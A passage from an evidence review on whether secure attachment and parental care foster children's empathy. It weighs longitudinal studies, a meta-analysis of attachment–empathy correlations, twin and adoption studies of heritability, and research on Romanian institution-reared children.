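In the same review, security made a larger difference to empathy among children who were below average at regulating their emotions. This makes sense if secure children can rely on others to calm them when they struggle to calm themselves. The review also found, however, that the adolescents least sensitive to others' feelings were those who regulated their emotions well but were high in attachment anxiety. They may use their emotional control to avoid being affected by other people's troubles. So regulation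 seems to help children who already feel secure, and may do little for those who do not.

### Does security come before concern?

Concern could also strengthen attachment, and comparing children at a single age cannot rule this out.

Murphy and Laible (2013), in *The influence of attachment security on preschool children's empathic concern*, tested both directions. They saw 69 children at 42 months and again at 48 months. At each age observers watched how the children responded to distress, which in this study was the crying of an infant, and mothers reported on their children's attachment. The researchers then asked two questions:

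- Does attachment at 42 months predict concern at 48 months among children who showed equal concern at 42 months?
- Does concern at 42 months predict attachment at 48 months?

Attachment security predicted later concern, but concern did not significantly predict later security. Murphy and Laible conclude that security leads to concern and not the reverse.

This is some of the best evidence on the direction of influence in young children, partly because mothers judged attachment and observers judged concern, so a mother who thinks well of her child could not have produced the link by rating both generously. The evidence is still weak, because with 69 children a real effect of concern on attachment could easily fail to reach significance. Stern also notes that Murphy and Laible found no link between attachment and concern when they measured both at the same age, which is odd if security has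 been encouraging concern since infancy. Perhaps the effect takes months to show, or the later link is partly due to chance. A third influence, such as a warm parent who both reassures her child and talks about other people's feelings, could also explain the link by raising security sooner than concern.

### Teenagers, their friends and their children

The longest studies start in adolescence. *Here for you* (Stern, Costello and colleagues, 2021) followed 184 American adolescents from age 14 to 18. The researchers interviewed them about their families at 14. According to The Conversation, the interviews measured how confident the teenagers were that they could explore and become independent while trusting others for safety and support. The researchers later observed the teenagers with their friends. According to the University of Virginia's *Teens With Secure Family Relationships ‘Pay It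 Forward’ With Empathy for Friends*, they looked for teenagers showing understanding, helping to solve the problem, offering emotional validation and engaging actively in the conversation.

Teenagers who were more secure at 14 gave their friends more of this support at 16, 17 and 18. The less secure ones started lower but narrowed the gap as they grew older (Medical Xpress, 2021). This gain fits better with the view that upbringing affects when concern appears than with the view that a secure bond is its only source. It could also mean that good friends gave these teenagers some of what their families had not.

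Friends also asked secure teenagers for support more often, and teenagers who were asked more often responded more. Secure teenagers may therefore give more support partly because their friends open up to them. If so, security affects concern partly by giving teenagers more chances to show it, and perhaps to practise it.

A second paper from the same long-running University of Virginia project, Stern, Bailey and colleagues' *Empathy across three generations* (2024), follows the participants into their thirties. When the participants were 13, the researchers filmed each of them asking their mother for help or advice with a problem. According to SRCD's interview with Stern, *25-Year Longitudinal Study Shows Mothers’ Empathy for Teens May Predict Teens’ Empathy* (2024), they scored how emotionally engaged the mother was, how well she understood the problem and how much help and support she gave.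 Every year until they were 19, the participants then talked with their closest friend about a problem the friend had, and the researchers scored the participants on the same kinds of behaviour.

Mothers who showed more empathy had teenagers who showed more empathy to their friends. Teenagers who gave their friends more support in late adolescence later reported more supportive parenting with their own children, and the more supportive parents had more empathic children at ages three to eight. Stern thinks close friendships are a "training ground" for the care that people later give their children.

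The evidence is stronger for the early steps of this chain than for the last one. Observers scored the mothers and the teenagers, but for the third generation, parents described both their own parenting and their child's empathy in surveys. A parent who sees herself as kind may see her child the same way. This step could include only participants who had become parents, and the researchers did not study fathers' empathy when the teenagers were 13. The generations in a family also share genes, which may explain some of the similarity between them.

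The chain is also weak evidence about attachment itself, because it runs from the mother's empathy to the teenager's. In her thesis, Stern expected secure attachment to explain the link between mothers' empathy and their preschoolers'. On some of her measures, more empathic mothers tended to have more empathic children, but attachment did not account for the link. That makes it more plausible that children copy their mothers or inherit something from them, though a study of 89 families could miss a modest effect of attachment.

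### How large is the link?

In *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents*, a meta-analysis, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) averaged the results of 50 studies from 12 countries, with 24,572 participants aged two to 20. The "range" in the table is the 95% confidence interval, which shows where the true average plausibly lies. The last column is the square of the correlation, calculated here from the unrounded figures.

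| What the researchers correlated | Samples | *r* | Range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure attachment and empathy of any kind | 51 | 0.26 | 0.22 to 0.30 | 6.7% |
| Secure attachment and affective empathy | 21 | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 2.7% |
| Secure attachment and cognitive empathy | 25 | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.32 | 6.8% |
| Secure attachment and empathy, published studies | 45 | 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.32 | 7.8% |
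| Secure attachment and empathy, unpublished studies | 6 | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.23 | 2.4% |
| Avoidant attachment and empathy | 11 | −0.10 | −0.20 to −0.01 | 1.1% |
| Anxious attachment and empathy | 13 | 0.03 | −0.10 to 0.17 | 0.1% |

Attachment is associated with about 7% of the variance between children in empathy of any kind, and with under 3% (0.163 × 0.163) of the variance in affective empathy. The rest is associated with other things, including measurement error.

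Of 100 children who are above average in security, about 50 would also be above average in empathy if the two were unrelated. If the correlation is 0.26 and scores follow a bell curve, the number is about 58. With a correlation of 0.16, it is about 55. Secure attachment is therefore a very weak predictor of whether a particular child will care when someone cries.

Even these correlations are slightly higher than those in the actual scores, because Xu and colleagues adjusted them upwards to estimate what they would be with perfectly reliable measures. If two questionnaires each had a reliability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is fairly typical, an adjusted correlation of 0.16 would correspond to about 0.13 in the actual scores.

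Studies with weak results are also less likely to be published, and the correlation in published studies was almost twice the 0.15 found in unpublished ones. Xu and colleagues found no sign of this bias in a standard test, but they advise caution because of the gap. Although 0.15 is a rough figure, based on only six samples, it is still reason to think that the true average is below 0.26.

However, these small correlations do not show that care is unimportant. Nearly all the children in these studies had at least one parent who looked after them, and Xu and colleagues excluded children with severe behaviour problems or mental disorders. Similarly, differences in diet might explain little of the difference in height among people who all eat enough, even though children need food to grow. The correlations show how much differences in security matter among children who mostly have someone to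 be attached to, but not what happens when a child has no one.

Empathy was slightly lower in more avoidant children and teenagers but no different in more anxious ones. This matches what Kestenbaum and colleagues saw in four-year-olds and resembles the couples experiments, in which avoidant adults had less desire to help. But the correlation for avoidance could plausibly be close to zero, and there were too few samples to explore why their results differed.

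### Why is the link weaker for affective empathy?

Empathic concern is a kind of affective empathy, which has one of the weakest links with security in the table. This is a problem for the claim that being cared for makes children care about others, but less of one if the measures are flawed, and there is some reason to think they are.

Researchers who count both the concern and distress scales of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index as affective empathy are averaging two different things. A secure child should score higher on concern and, if anything, lower on distress. If security correlated at 0.30 with concern and −0.05 with distress, the average would be about 0.13, which would hide most of the link with concern. Xu and colleagues offer this explanation for why studies that used the Index gave an average correlation of 0.19, whereas studies that used another questionnaire, the Basic Empathy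 Scale, gave 0.37.

The variation in the results also fits this explanation. Xu and colleagues attribute about 91% of the variation in their affective empathy figures to differences between results from the same sample. We would expect this if researchers gave the same teenagers separate scales for concern and distress and got different answers. This is only weak evidence, because a study may also report attachment to mothers, fathers and friends separately, which could produce the same pattern.

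Security may improve children's understanding of other people more than their concern for them, which would be less welcome for attachment theory. In their 2022 review, Martins and colleagues describe secure relationships as places where children can express and talk about feelings. Such talk would teach a child to recognise sadness, but not necessarily to be troubled by it. Iannotti and colleagues observed young children and found the opposite pattern, with attachment predicting comforting but not emotional understanding. I can't draw a firm conclusion from this result, and the obvious next step would be to pool the studies that report empathic concern separately.

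### Who answers the questions?

The average participant in the meta-analysis was 14, and in most of the studies teenagers filled in questionnaires about both their relationships and their own empathy. A teenager who wants to look good will report a loving family and a lot of empathy, and one in a bad mood that day may report neither. Both effects make the two scores rise and fall together, even if a teenager's family has nothing to do with how he treats people.

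Studies that use observers avoid this problem, but they are scarce. Of the 16 studies in Martins and colleagues' 2022 review, two observed prosocial behaviour directly and 11 measured everything at one time. Results across the 16 studies were mixed. The review counts nine studies with a significant link between attachment and prosocial behaviour in its summary and 11 in its discussion. Neither count measures the strength of the link, because statistical significance also depends on sample size. Beier and colleagues, who observed children directly, found a robust link between security and spontaneous helping.

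The thesis *Fostering Empathy in Children* measured children's attachment with a set of unfinished stories and their empathy by observation, the mother's report and the child's own report. Observers saw more empathy in more secure children, but neither the children nor their mothers reported more of it. A mother's supportive response to her child's distress predicted empathy only in the mother's own report. Questionnaires can therefore hide a link between attachment and empathy as well as inflate one.

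There is also no sign in Xu and colleagues' figures that the link comes entirely from questionnaires. In the nine samples that tested empathy with a task, the average correlation with security was 0.22, close to the overall figure.

### Early bonds or present relationships?

Attachment theory gives special weight to the bond formed in infancy, but a questionnaire given at 14 measures how a teenager gets on with people now. The Inventory of Parent and Peer Attachment, the most common questionnaire in the studies that Martins and colleagues reviewed, covers friends as well as parents. A teenager's answers may reflect good recent relationships as much as a good bond in infancy.

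By adolescence, empathy has also had years to shape those relationships. *Linking Parent–Child and Peer Relationship Quality to Empathy in Adolescence*, a 2019 meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.18 between empathy and the quality of teenagers' relationships with their parents, and 0.29 for relationships with peers. We would expect the stronger link with peers if empathy helps people make and keep friends, because teenagers choose their friends and can lose them by being unkind, whereas parents usually stay. Xu and colleagues, who looked specifically at secure attachment, found no such difference between parents and peers. They describe a "cascade" in which security encourages empathy in early childhood and empathy strengthens friendships later on. This is plausible, but the studies are mostly cross-sectional, so they cannot test it.

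Measuring attachment in infancy does not fully separate its effects from those of later care, because a sensitive mother usually goes on being sensitive. Belsky and Fearon separated the two in 2002, using a large American study of child care. They took children's attachment at 15 months, their mothers' sensitivity at 24 months and a broad set of social and cognitive measures at 36 months. Secure children who later received sensitive care did best, and children who had neither advantage did worst. Insecure children who later received sensitive care did better than secure children who did not.

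The measures at 36 months did not include concern, so the finding applies to concern only by analogy. If it does apply, the empathy that Kestenbaum and colleagues observed in four-year-olds may have been due as much to the care the children were still getting as to their attachment in infancy. Separating the two influences on concern would require studying children whose care changed after infancy, or running an experiment that changed it.

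## Which parts of parenting matter, and how much is genetic?

Researchers who know that a child is securely attached still do not know which of her parents' actions made her secure, or whether the same actions affect her concern for others. Suppose a girl pushes a boy off a swing and falls over herself. Her father can do several things that psychologists study separately:

- Warmth: he is affectionate with her and enjoys her company, whether or not she is upset.
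- Response to distress: he notices that she has hurt herself and comforts her.
- Explanation of harm: he tells her that the boy is crying because she pushed him.
- Harsh discipline: he shouts at her, threatens her or hits her.

Affectionate parents tend to be good at comforting, so a researcher who measures only affection may credit it with the effects of comforting. Parents and children also share genes, and a kind father may have a kind daughter for that reason alone.

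### Is comfort more important than affection?

Maayan Davidov and Joan Grusec measured warmth and response to distress separately in the parents of 106 children aged six to eight. They reported in *Untangling the links of parental responsiveness to distress and warmth* (2006) that children whose mothers responded well to their distress showed more empathy and were readier to help. Mothers' warmth was linked instead to children managing their positive feelings better and, among boys, to getting on better with other children.

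Parents' response to distress, but not their warmth, also predicted how well children managed negative feelings. Davidov and Grusec found that this skill statistically linked a mother's response to distress with her child's empathy. We would expect this if soothing teaches children to stay calm near someone who is upset, since warmth such as a bedtime hug gives them no practice at calming down. But a calm temperament could again make a child both easier to comfort and more attentive to others.

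Davidov's later work with infants gave a similar result. In *Which Aspects of Parenting Predict the Development of Empathic Concern* (2025), Orlitsky and colleagues reported that mothers' response to their infants' distress predicted empathic concern, even after the researchers controlled for the infants' earlier empathy and other forms of parenting. Mothers' responsiveness or affection when infants were not distressed did not predict it. Because the researchers controlled for earlier empathy, it is less likely that mothers were simply responding more to infants who already showed concern. The result may also help explain why ratings of mothers during cheerful play often predict concern weakly.

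*Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits* (2018), a study of the general population, reports that children had fewer callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of concern for others, between the ages of two and a half and five if their mothers had been warm and sensitive to their distress at seven months. Children whose mothers had been low in both had the highest risk of these traits. Warmth therefore mattered in this study, and it may partly make up for poor comforting.

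The children's attachment did not explain the link in this study, nor did it explain the link between mothers' and preschoolers' empathy in Stern's thesis. These results fit poorly with the view that good care produces concern by making children secure. They fit better with the view that children learn to regulate their emotions from being soothed, or that they copy the kindness they receive.

The thesis *Fostering Empathy in Children* doesn't fit the other studies, because it found that mothers' supportive responses predicted empathy only in the mothers' own reports. This counts only a little against the other studies, since the mothers only said how they would respond, which is a weaker measure than filming what they do.

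### Explaining harm and involving children

A child can also learn that her own actions hurt people. Zahn-Waxler, Radke-Yarrow and King (1979), in *Child Rearing and Children's Prosocial Initiations toward Victims of Distress*, followed toddlers for nine months. They looked at how the children responded to distress they had seen or caused, and how their mothers behaved in similar situations. Children were more likely to help and to make amends if their mothers were more empathic, or if their mothers explained, with evident feeling, how the child had hurt someone.

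Hoffman thought explanations work because they draw a child's attention to the other person's needs without upsetting her so much that she thinks only of herself. A father who calmly says that the boy's arm hurts may do this, but if he screams it, his daughter may worry mainly about him. The mothers in the 1979 study showed feeling, which suggests that some emotion helps children take in the explanation. However, the study was small, and mothers may explain more to children who already listen.

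Some ways of encouraging kindness probably affect behaviour more than feeling. According to *Here, there and everywhere*, toddlers whose parents involve them in everyday chores help and share more in later tests. A child used to fetching things may bring a crying boy his teddy more readily without being any more troubled by his crying.

### Mothers, children and the brain's response to distress

The studies discussed so far measure children's behavior. Levy, Goldstein and Feldman (2019), in *The neural development of empathy is sensitive to caregiving and early trauma*, followed children for about nine years and then measured their brain activity, to see whether synchrony between mother and child predicts how the child's brain later responds to other people's distress.

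They scanned 84 Israeli children, half of whom had grown up in Sderot, a town about 10 km from Gaza that has been under rocket fire for over 20 years. The other half lived in comparable towns near Tel Aviv. The study had three main steps:

1. When the children were about three, the researchers filmed each mother and child playing at home for ten minutes.
2. When they were about nine, the researchers filmed two seven-minute conversations between them, one pleasant and one about a conflict. Coders scored synchrony in both sets of films.
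3. When they were about 12, the children looked at photographs while a magnetoencephalography scanner recorded the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Some photographs showed people of their age in everyday distress, such as exam stress, and others showed people tying their shoelaces or reading. The children had to imagine how each person felt.

About a second after a distressing photograph appeared, the children's brains produced a stronger alpha rhythm (brain waves of 7 to 12 cycles per second) than after a neutral one. The signal came mainly from two neighbouring regions that are active both when people share others' feelings and when they reason about them. The response was stronger in children who had experienced more synchrony with their mothers (standardised coefficient 0.38), and synchrony accounted for about 11% of the variation in the response between children.

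Growing up under rocket fire did not directly change this response. The war seems to have weakened it indirectly, though, because mothers and children in Sderot had somewhat less synchrony (3.45 on average, compared with 3.88 for the other families). The researchers had also tested the children's fearfulness at age three by having an experimenter put on increasingly frightening masks. Fearfulness did not significantly predict the response, which is modest evidence against the idea that a child's temperament explains both her relationship with her mother and her reaction to others.

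The study is much weaker as evidence that care produces concern. The brain response did not correlate with the children's own ratings of how easily they took the other person's perspective, and nobody observed whether the children comforted anyone. The synchrony score at nine also included how empathically mother and child spoke to each other, for example whether a child acknowledged that leaving clothes on the floor is annoying. So the researchers were partly using a child's empathy at nine to predict her brain's response to distress at 12. They scanned 84 of the original 232 children, although those 84 had similar synchrony and fearfulness at the start to the children who dropped out. Levy and colleagues say that their findings do not show cause and effect, and shared genes could also explain the link.

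### How do researchers separate genes from upbringing?

The effect of harsh parenting on children is hard to isolate. Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, studied 550 adolescent twins. Parents who scored higher on the interpersonal and emotional side of psychopathy, which includes callousness and shallow feeling, were harsher and less warm, and their teenagers had more callous-unemotional traits. The harshness may have made the teenagers callous, the teenagers may have inherited their callousness, or their difficult behaviour may have made their parents harsher.

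Twin studies can help to separate these explanations. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in empathy than fraternal twins, genes probably contribute. Researchers divide the differences between children into three parts:

- Heritability is the share that goes with genetic differences.
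- Shared environment is the share due to influences that make children of one family alike and are not genetic.
- The remainder, which researchers call the non-shared environment, covers experiences that make twins differ, as well as errors in measurement.

The largest study of this kind with toddlers provides real numbers. In Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, in *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* (2008), the average correlation between identical twins' scores at 36 months was 0.33, and the average for fraternal twins was 0.19. A simple calculation splits up the differences:

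1. The gap between the correlations is 0.33 − 0.19 = 0.14. Identical twins share twice as much of their varying genes as fraternal twins, so this gap reflects half of the genetic effect. Heritability is therefore 2 × 0.14 = 0.28, or 28%.
2. Genes explain 0.28 of the identical twins' correlation of 0.33. The other 0.05 must come from growing up together, so shared environment is 5%.
3. Identical twins would correlate at 1 if genes and home explained everything and the measure were perfect. The remainder is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, or 67%.

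At 14 months the correlations were 0.35 for identical twins and 0.32 for fraternal twins. The same calculation gives a heritability of 6%, a shared environment of 29% and a remainder of 65%. So the twins were alike mostly because of their shared home at 14 months, and mostly because of their genes at the older age.

The method assumes that parents treat fraternal twins as similarly as identical twins. If parents treat identical twins more alike, and this makes the twins more similar in empathy, the calculation will count some of the effect of upbringing as genetic. Knafo and Plomin (2006) consider the assumption reasonable but advise against reading too much precision into the results.

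### Does the genetic part grow with age?

Knafo and colleagues studied 409 pairs of twins in Colorado at 14, 20, 24 and 36 months. At each age, the mother and an experimenter each pretended to hurt themselves once at home and once in the laboratory, while the other twin was out of the room. A different observer scored each twin, so that one twin's reaction would not influence the other's score.

The researchers scored empathic concern and hypothesis testing, their measure of cognitive empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate a common empathy factor, a general tendency that influences both reactions towards both adults. The table gives their estimates for this factor and the corresponding figures for empathic concern towards the mother, calculated here by combining the estimates for the factor with those for concern alone.

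| Age in months | Common factor: genes | Common factor: shared environment | Common factor: remainder | Concern for mother: genes | Concern for mother: shared environment | Concern for mother: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0% | 69% | 31% | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| 20 | 0% | 56% | 44% | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| 24 | 34% | 30% | 36% | 15% | 13% | 72% |
| 36 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 19% | 0% | 81% |

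The genetic share of the common factor grew from zero to almost half in less than two years, while the shared environment's share fell from over two thirds to zero. These figures are uncertain, and the plausible range for heritability at 24 months ran from 0% to 74%. When the researchers averaged each child's empathy scores and followed them over time, the shared environment's share fell from 43% at 14 months to 9% at 36 months, so the influence of the home may not have disappeared entirely.

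In the table, the common factor at 14 months explained 58% of the differences in how children investigated their mother's injury, but only 26% of the differences in their concern for her, so it should not be equated with concern. The large early effect of the home is therefore mainly on curiosity about what has happened. The home explained 18% of the differences in empathic concern towards the mother.

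Genetic and family influences explain less than half of the differences in concern, and much of the rest is probably measurement error. Children's concern for their mothers in the laboratory correlated at only 0.24 with their concern at home, and their concern for the experimenter correlated at 0.16. Some toddlers will have been tired or distracted on one of the days. Better measures would probably make both influences look larger.

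The tendency of more empathic children to help more also came mostly from the remainder. Each twin may have experiences of her own that increase both concern and helping. The researchers also scored both reactions in the same scenes, so a child's good mood during one scene could have made her both look more concerned and help more.

### How heritable is empathy after early childhood?

Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020), in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, combined the results of twin studies. They estimated the heritability of emotional empathy, which they define as sharing others' emotions, at 48.3% (range 41.3% to 50.6%), and that of cognitive empathy at 26.9% (range 18.1% to 35.8%). In studies that measured cognitive empathy with performance tests, the shared environment explained 11.9% of the differences (range 2.6% to 21.0%).

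Attachment also had a stronger link with cognitive than with affective empathy. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children’s Emotion Recognition*, tested 344 seven-year-old twins on recognising emotions from faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, which suggests that differences in this skill came from their homes rather than their genes.

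However, emotional empathy includes emotional contagion as well as empathic concern, so 48% is not an estimate of how heritable empathic concern is.

Heritability estimates also depend on how researchers measure empathy. In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents rated their own twins' empathy, and genes accounted for 59% of the differences and shared environment for 15%. Parents who think of identical twins as the same may rate them as more alike than they are, which would raise the heritability estimate. *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children’s affective knowledge* summarises an earlier meta-analysis by some of Abramson's colleagues, in which heritability was 35% and the effect of shared environment was negligible.

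Studies that look directly at DNA produce lower estimates of heritability than twin studies. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* covered 46,861 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe who had filled in an empathy questionnaire. The common genetic variants measured accounted for about 11% of the differences in their scores. Some gap is expected because such studies miss rare variants, but twin studies may also overstate the role of genes. The researchers found no single variant with a reliable effect, so if empathy is heritable, it probably depends on many genes that each have a small influence.

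### What does a shared environment near zero mean?

A shared-environment estimate near zero means that growing up in the same home did not make the twins in a study noticeably more alike than their genes would make them. For several reasons, this does not show that parents hardly matter.

Twin studies, like the correlations between attachment and empathy, explain differences among children who nearly all had someone to look after them. They cannot show whether a child could develop concern for others without that care.

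Estimates of genetic and environmental influence depend on which homes a study includes, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a group of ordinary families genes explain 47% of the differences in children's concern, shared environment explains none, and the remainder explains 53%. Suppose also that a tenth of these families are replaced with ones in which nobody comforts the children, and that this lowers those children's concern by 1.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a child's score from the average). Shared environment would then explain about 17% of all the differences, and heritability would drop from 47% to 39%, although nobody's genes had changed.

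The families in the studies came from a fairly narrow range of backgrounds. The Colorado parents averaged 14.5 years of education, compared with 12.5 for parents of newborns in the state, and over 90% of the families were white. Families in serious trouble are probably less likely to sign up for several years of home visits. We can therefore infer very little from these results about children who grow up in institutions or with severe neglect.

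Parents can also affect children without making them alike. A mother may comfort one twin more than the other, or one twin may take to heart a scolding that the other ignores. Twin studies count these effects in the remainder, the variation not attributed to genes or shared environment, along with illness, friends and measurement error. Parents might therefore be important to each child even when the estimated effect of shared environment is zero, but a large remainder is not in itself evidence that they are.

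The effect of upbringing may be largest at the extremes. Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues (2011), in *共感性形成要因の検討*, asked about 450 pairs of Japanese twins aged 14 to 33 about their own empathy and how warm their parents had been. The shared environment had no effect on empathy overall, but it had a significant effect among twins who reported very high or very low parental warmth. This is consistent with the idea that poor care has a large effect and that differences between ordinary homes have little, although the study relied on what the twins remembered.

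### Do children shape the way parents treat them?

Shikishima and colleagues also used their data to ask why people with warm parents are more empathic. They compared one twin's memory of parental warmth with the other twin's empathy. If the two are more strongly correlated in identical than in fraternal pairs, the same genes must influence both. Shared genes accounted for most of the link between warmth and empathy, and the researchers concluded that the link does not support the idea that warm parenting nurtures empathy.

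A child's genes could influence how warm her parents are, or how warm she remembers them being. Children may differ from birth in how affectionate or fretful they are, and parents respond to this. An easily comforted baby who smiles a lot will probably get more cuddles than one who arches her back and screams. Genes may also influence how people remember their childhood, so that a generally warm person remembers warmer parents. The Japanese study cannot separate these explanations, because the twins reported both the warmth and the empathy.

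Adoptive families provide a better test, because children do not share genes with their adoptive parents. *Family interactions in toddlerhood influence social competence in preschool age* (2022) reports that adoptive mothers and their children influenced each other. Toddlers who were quicker to get angry at 18 months had adoptive mothers who were more overreactive, responding to them more harshly, at 27 months. Children whose adoptive mothers were more overreactive at 18 months had more trouble regulating themselves at 27 months, but the children's trouble regulating themselves did not in turn predict the parenting.

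A difficult child's effect on a parent also depends on the parent. In *Mothers' and Fathers' Personality, Infants' Anger Proneness, and Responsive Parenting* (2025), mothers with more psychological distress were less responsive to their infants. The effect was about twice as large for infants who got angry very easily as for infants of average temperament.

Teenagers who lack concern for others may get less affection as a result. *Parenting Under Pressure* (2025) reports that young people with "limited prosocial emotions", a diagnostic label close to callous-unemotional traits, saw their mothers as less warm, with a correlation of around −0.2. Mothers may withdraw from children who show no remorse, but a mother's coldness may also make a child callous, or these children may notice less of the warmth they receive. The study did not compare twins or adoptive families, so it adds to our knowledge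 of how parents and children affect each other but not to the evidence on genes.

Children's effects on their parents also complicate the interpretation of heritability. Suppose a baby's genes make her smile more, her smiles bring her more comfort, and the comfort makes her more concerned about others. A twin study would count this whole sequence as genetic, although the last step depends on her parents' care. If her parents were depressed and did not respond to her smiles, the same genes might make no difference to her concern for others.

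### What is left of the effect of parenting once genes are allowed for?

The best studies that account for genetic influence look at callous-unemotional traits, which seem to be strongly heritable. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, used mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of British twins at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in the children's starting level and 43.6% of the differences in how their traits changed, so other influences played a larger part in the change than in the starting level.

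*Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* describes mixed findings on the influence of the shared environment in children up to age 12, whereas studies of teenagers and adults find little or no influence. This could mean that homes have more influence when children are small, as in the Colorado study of empathy.

If these traits are so heritable, a link between cold parenting and callous children might be entirely genetic. Hyde, Waller and colleagues tested this in *Heritable and nonheritable pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviors* (2016), which followed 561 adoptive families. They asked the biological mothers about their history of severe antisocial behaviour, observed how much the adoptive mothers praised and encouraged the children at 18 months, and assessed the children's callous-unemotional behaviour at 27 months.

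Adopted children whose biological mothers had a more antisocial history showed more callous-unemotional behaviour, even though they had had little or no contact with these mothers. Children whose adoptive mothers gave more positive reinforcement showed less of this behaviour. The inherited risk also had less effect among children whose adoptive mothers gave a lot of positive reinforcement.

The adoptive mothers' influence cannot come from genes they shared with the children. Part of it could reflect the children's own behavior, though, because a toddler who is already pleasant is easier to praise. The protection against inherited risk is still important because it shows how a trait can be heritable and yet depend on how parents treat the child.

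Comparing identical twins is another way to rule out genes. Identical twins have the same genes and the same home, so if a mother is warmer to one twin and that twin is less callous, neither genes nor the general character of the home can explain the difference. *Parenting is an environmental predictor of callous-unemotional traits and aggression* (Waller, Hyde and colleagues, 2018) compared 227 pairs of identical twins. The twin who received harsher parenting was more aggressive and more callous-unemotional than the other, and the twin who received more warmth was less callous-unemotional.

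Dotterer and colleagues used the same design with teenagers. Differences in parenting were again associated with differences in callous-unemotional traits, but the link with warmth was weaker than in childhood. This may be because parents have less influence on teenagers, who spend more time with friends, or because of who did the rating, since different people notice different things about a teenager.

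Identical twins can still differ for reasons that are not genetic. One may have been ill as a baby or had a bad year at school, and may have become more withdrawn and harder to love. The mother's coolness would then be a response to the twin's behaviour. Comparing twins also misses what a parent does equally for both, such as being kind to them every day, so it may understate how much parenting matters overall.

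Parenting probably has some effect on how much concern children show, even after allowing for genes, but the effect is modest in ordinary homes. The correlation between kind parents and kind children overstates this effect, partly because parents and children share genes and partly because kind children are easier to love. If the Japanese results hold more widely, genes may explain most of the link between warmth and empathy in ordinary families. The adoption and identical-twin studies suggest that genes do not explain all of the link, at least for callous-unemotional traits.

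The studies with the best controls for genes measured parents' warmth, praise and harshness, and used ratings of children's callousness. The studies that point to comforting as the most important part of parenting often measured empathic concern more directly, but they did not use twins or adoptive families, so some of the link between comforting and concern could be genetic too. A researcher could test this by filming how a parent responds when each of two identical twins is upset, then observing how each twin reacts to someone else's distress. Randomly assigning children to foster care, as one study of response to distress has done, also avoids the problem, because the children's genes cannot influence which group they join.

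## What happens to children whose needs meet no steady caregiver?

The clearest way to test whether having needs is enough would be to study a child who has enough food and suffers no abuse, but has nobody who stays to look after her. Raising children this way on purpose would be unethical, although researchers have done it with animals. The closest human case is institutional rearing, in which children grow up in groups with many children per caregiver and frequent changes of staff. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that upwards of 2.7 million children worldwide may be living in care that a state or court has arranged outside their families. That figure includes children living with foster families or relatives, as well as those in institutions.

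### What do institutions lack besides a steady caregiver?

Much of the research concerns the Romanian institutions of the 1980s, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) describe extremely poor hygiene, too little food, little personal care and very little stimulation. Earlier papers from the same project describe children who spent most of the day in cots, had few toys, heard little talk from staff and drank gruel from propped-up bottles. Many children died of infections, and some estimates put the death rate at 40% each winter.

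The Romanian institutions left children without a steady caregiver and also left their other needs unmet. A hungry baby, for example, might have stayed hungry. Poor food and repeated illness can slow a child's development. A child whom adults rarely talk to has fewer chances to learn words for feelings, and if nobody comes when other children cry, she has few examples of comforting to copy. Any of these could make her seem less concerned about others.

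Children in institutions may also differ from other children before they arrive. Some of their mothers may have smoked, drunk alcohol or been under great stress during pregnancy, and the children may have inherited some of the difficulties that led their parents to give them up. In the study by Sonuga-Barke and colleagues, 33% of the Romanian children who stayed longest in institutions had weighed less than 2.5 kg at birth, compared with 12% of the British adoptees.

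The psychologist Megan Gunnar has classified institutions by which of children's needs they meet. *Role of Institutionalization in Interoception, Emotion Regulation, and Prosocial Behavior* (Cuadros, Escobar-Falla and colleagues, 2026) describes her third level as institutions that meet all of these needs except the need for lasting relationships with the same caregivers. Studying children from such institutions would come close to isolating the effect of having no steady caregiver. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues cite studies of children from institutions with better care who have problems similar to those of the Romanian children, so hunger and dirt probably don't fully explain those problems.

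### Romanian children adopted into British families

After Ceaușescu's regime fell, British families adopted many children from these institutions. The child psychiatrist Michael Rutter started the English and Romanian Adoptees study to follow them. He and his colleagues recruited 165 Romanian children, who had arrived in the UK aged between two weeks and 43 months, and 52 British adoptees who had not suffered deprivation. They assessed the children at 6, 11 and 15, and again between 22 and 25.

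Adoptive parents often choose the healthiest children first, so those who stay longest in an institution may have had more problems from the start. This design is unusual in largely avoiding that bias, because the length of a child's stay depended largely on her age when the regime fell. The children then moved into stable and mostly well-off families, and only one adoption broke down. However, children who had stayed longer were also older when they left, so the researchers could not tell whether length of deprivation or age mattered more.

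The researchers compared 98 children who had spent more than six months in an institution with 67 who had spent less, including 21 who came straight from family homes. They chose six months as the cutoff because their earlier analyses had found that problems rose sharply among children with 6 to 12 months of deprivation. Children who had spent less than six months in an institution were much like the British adoptees on most measures at most ages.

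Those above six months had higher rates of overfriendliness to strangers, autism-like features, and inattention and overactivity, and these problems lasted into adulthood. They were also much more likely to have an IQ below 80 at ages 6 and 11, but this difference had gone by their early twenties. That makes it harder to attribute their social difficulties to a general delay in development, though early understimulation could affect social skills for longer than it affects IQ.

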